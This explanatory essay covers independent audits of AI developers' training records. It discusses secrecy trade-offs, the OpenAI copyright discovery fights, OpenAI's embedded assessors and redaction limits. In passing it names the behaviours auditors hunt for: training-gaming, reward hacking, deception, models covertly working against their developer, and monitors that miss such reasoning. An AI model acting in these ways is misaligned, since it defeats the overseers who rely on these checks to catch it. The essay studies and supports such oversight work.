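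## Sharing development records without giving away secrets

To check a grader or search a training set, an auditor has to see material that the developer's competitors would also want. The developer can make a strong case for refusing. It may have found its training methods through hundreds of experiments, which a rival who learned the methods could skip. Its records also contain private information, such as the medical worries and family quarrels that customers describe to a chatbot. Some records could also help people cause harm. A list of terms for filtering out biological weapons research is also a rough guide to finding that research, and a description of a safety filter can help someone get around it.

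An audit also takes up the time of staff, often the few who understand a training run. Auditors may work for several companies, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. GovAI adds that evaluators might uncover improprieties, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal action. Companies already facing lawsuits from authors and newspapers have an obvious reason to worry about this.

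### Secrets that fit in a sentence

In its proposal for training-run assessments, Apollo Research separates diffuse secrets from concentrated ones. Diffuse secrets are valuable only in bulk, so a competitor would gain almost nothing from one page of a training set but a great deal from all of it. Concentrated secrets fit in a few sentences. An evaluator who learns that a developer got better results by changing one step of its algorithm could pass that on from memory, which network controls can't prevent.

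Apollo counts training data and raw chains of thought as diffuse. A rival could train its own model on another company's reasoning text, but it would need a lot of it. Apollo counts algorithmic details, model architecture and the sources of reinforcement learning data as concentrated. Other records fall somewhere in between:

| Record | Kind of secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Diffuse | A small part of it is worth little |
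| Transcripts with reasoning | Diffuse | A rival would need many to train on |
| Fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning tasks | Mixed | A valuable set can be small, and one task can give away the idea behind hundreds |
| Source code | Mixed | The whole codebase is large, but a new technique may take ten lines |
| Hyperparameters and architecture | Concentrated | The important ones fit on a page |
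| Names of data suppliers | Concentrated | A rival could call the same suppliers |

A limit on how much data an auditor can export works well for secrets that are spread across a large dataset. At four bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes. An auditor who may export 10 megabytes a day could take 25 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each day, but would need 164 years to copy 1% of the dataset. The same limit gives much less protection to a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples of 1,000 tokens each, which she could export in four days, and none to the hyperparameters, which fit easily within one day's limit.

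Personal data and hazardous details don't fit this scale, because their danger has little to do with commercial value. Disclosing one patient's notes can harm that patient, and one page of laboratory instructions can be dangerous however slowly it is disclosed. A developer can remove names, or have a specialist review the sensitive part, as Thiel did with suspected abuse images.

The hardest secrets to share are those that a few details would give away, and judgements about risk often depend on them. Companies had to tell METR about their models' architecture before it could conclude that current models have to write down elaborate plans. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

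### What each safeguard costs the audit

The usual compromise is for the auditor to work at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers. GovAI argues that this is a safer way to give her access to sensitive systems than a remote review, and points out that inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site. But it limits the tools she can use. An auditor with a million transcripts needs AI to help read them, and on an isolated machine she might have to use the developer's own model, which could share the faults she is looking for. The company may also be able to see what she searches for. According to Reuters, companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. This might prevent leaks, but it would discourage staff from telling an evaluator something their managers would dislike.

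An export limit matters more after the auditor leaves than while she is on site. If someone disputes her findings six months later, most of the evidence will be on the company's computers.

A developer can also keep the data private and run the evaluator's searches itself. In Apollo's version, the evaluator writes instructions for a scoring model that looks for signs of training-gaming in each transcript, and the developer returns only the scores. If the scoring model flags 40,000 of 10 million transcripts, the evaluator can't tell without reading any of them whether they show training-gaming or something harmless, such as homework questions about exam graders. Apollo expects evaluators to need some raw data to improve their instructions. It suggests returning only the highest-scoring transcripts, or those on which several scoring models disagree most. This would expose false alarms, but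 not a transcript that every scoring model wrongly rated as harmless, so the evaluator should also ask for a small random sample of low-scoring transcripts. The evaluator still has to trust that the developer searched every transcript.

Some developers may prefer to share records from an older model, whose methods are less secret, or from a short stretch of training between two checkpoints. Apollo proposes both as pilots, and they are a good way to develop audit methods but a poor way to judge a current model. Records from last year's run can't show whether this year's grader has a loophole. Records from a short stretch can show only what happened during it, and if the developer picks the stretch, it may be unrepresentative, like any sample the developer chooses.

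For concentrated secrets, the main protection is a non-disclosure agreement. GovAI also suggests vetting evaluators and agreeing on cooling-off periods, which restrict the work they can take on afterwards. According to Reuters, companies have discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That request is reasonable, but it would limit what Apollo thinks is a major advantage of outside evaluators, which is that they can use the same expertise at several companies. It would also require more evaluators. Covering four companies at once with separate teams of six would take 24 people, and not many people can do this work.

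Sharing secrets with half a dozen vetted evaluators probably adds little to the risk that a developer already takes with its own researchers. No contract can make evaluators forget what they learn, but that is also true of employees who leave to join competitors. The developer has a stronger objection if the evaluators routinely work with one rival after another.

### Searching OpenAI's data for newspaper articles

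Copyright lawsuits have already forced OpenAI to let hostile outsiders look through its training data. In a case brought by a group of authors, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the authors' representatives could inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring in recording devices. They could take notes, but not copy the data into them.

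*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. OpenAI gave the *Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines on which their lawyers and experts could search the training data for their articles. The publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching between November 1 and November 14, 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The publishers said they couldn't use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles, and had to repeat the work. They had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

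OpenAI gave a different account. It said that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It also said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

Whoever was at fault, the publishers were keeping their results on a machine the other side controlled. An auditor in the same position should ask for a regular backup that the developer's engineers cannot alter, and for a rule that nobody changes her machine without her written consent. The backup could be encrypted and kept in the developer's building, so it need not put secrets at risk.

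In a later dispute in the same litigation, the publishers wanted to see how ChatGPT used their work, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI may well have been right about the 99.99%, but the publishers could not have checked what its search had missed, or worked out how common any behaviour was, from conversations OpenAI had picked.

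### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

An auditor without a court order sees only what the company agrees to show her. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Altman followed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors the company signed up in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models).

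| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
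| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

On paper, this is a lot of outside-the-box access. The records of changes made during training, for example, sound much like the repair log Apollo requested in its proposal. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within its chosen run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again.

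Apollo's assessment is due to last four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

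Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company.

Critics soon pointed out that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards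 exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging. An auditor can request a document only if she has some idea that it exists, and employees are the people most likely to tell her.

According to Anthropic, the six METR staff are to have almost the same access as its own risk-assessment team, so they should be able to open whatever those employees can open, unless the company makes an exception. OpenAI's agreements, by contrast, list what the assessors may see, and the assessors have to ask for anything else. GovAI recommends something closer to Anthropic's approach, in which evaluators should get whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

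### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

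The scope matters because Apollo planned to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. With records from one part of one run, Apollo could say something about the first claim for that part, but very little about internal use. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo quoted by Faisal, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

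The two accounts may be partly compatible. Chen was talking about initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one run and add more later. OpenAI had also promised only "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which gave it considerable discretion. But OpenAI had listed monitoring systems, flagged behaviours and several kinds of record as part of the first stage, and one part of one model's training seems unlikely to cover all of that. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, and it had warned from the start that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Talks were continuing as of December 5.

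The dispute would have been easier to settle if the agreement had named the training runs, dates and systems, and specified what would happen if the parties disagreed. Apollo could at least complain in public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access.

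### Who controls the findings

In September Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

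Under the November agreements, OpenAI can't stop Apollo or Transluce from publishing a report, but it can affect what goes in:

- **Redactions.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has to give OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
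- **Conversations.** Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.
- **Internal models.** Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete version.

The last of these is a serious gap for public readers. A company's most capable models may be unreleased, and a finding about one of them would go to the board committee but not to the customers, competitors or legislators who might want to act on it.

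In its published principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception. Publishing that finding wouldn't help an attacker much, and a long delay would leave people using the model without knowing about it.

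Both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and its announcement describes it as an essential part of the agreement. GovAI wants evaluators to also state whether each redaction is material to the report's conclusions.

### How much to believe a redacted audit

The effect of redaction on a reader's confidence depends on whether she can tell that it happened. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain serious fault. The auditor would find the fault 70% of the time if it existed and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor can publish everything, a clean report reduces the chance of a fault to

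(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

Now suppose the company could remove half of such findings without leaving a trace. A faulty model would get a clean report 65% of the time, and the chance after a clean report would be

(0.2 × 0.65) ÷ (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8) = 14%

The secret veto removes more than half of the reassurance, even if the company never used it on this report. Giving the auditor a right to disclose material redactions restores most of it, because a reader who sees no such disclosure can assume that the company removed nothing important. If the auditor says that redactions affected a conclusion, the reader should give that conclusion little weight but need not distrust the rest.

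How much the reader learns also depends on what the company removed. If it removed the evidence but left the conclusion, the reader has to rely on the auditor's judgement and reputation, as with much of METR's November review of Anthropic. The conclusion still has some value, especially if the auditor has criticised the same company before. If the company removed the conclusion, the reader learns nothing on that point.

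Limits on scope are easier to overlook than redactions, because they leave no visible mark. A report on one part of one training run could be complete, unredacted and entirely favourable, and a newspaper might still summarise it as "auditors find no sign of scheming at OpenAI". Readers can check for this by comparing the claims the auditor set out to test with the records she saw, and by looking for a list of refused requests.

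### What outsiders can demand in the United States

Outside auditors in the United States have no general right to see a developer's records. An auditor couldn't enforce Amodei's and Altman's pledges in court.

A White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen any records. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents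 its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

State laws are more binding but narrower. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. According to GovAI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit could find that a company had complied without determining whether its model was safe.

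The FRONTIER Act is a proposed federal law and gives auditors no rights unless Congress passes it. For now, the EU's AI Office has clearer powers to demand training records from American developers than any independent auditor in the United States has.
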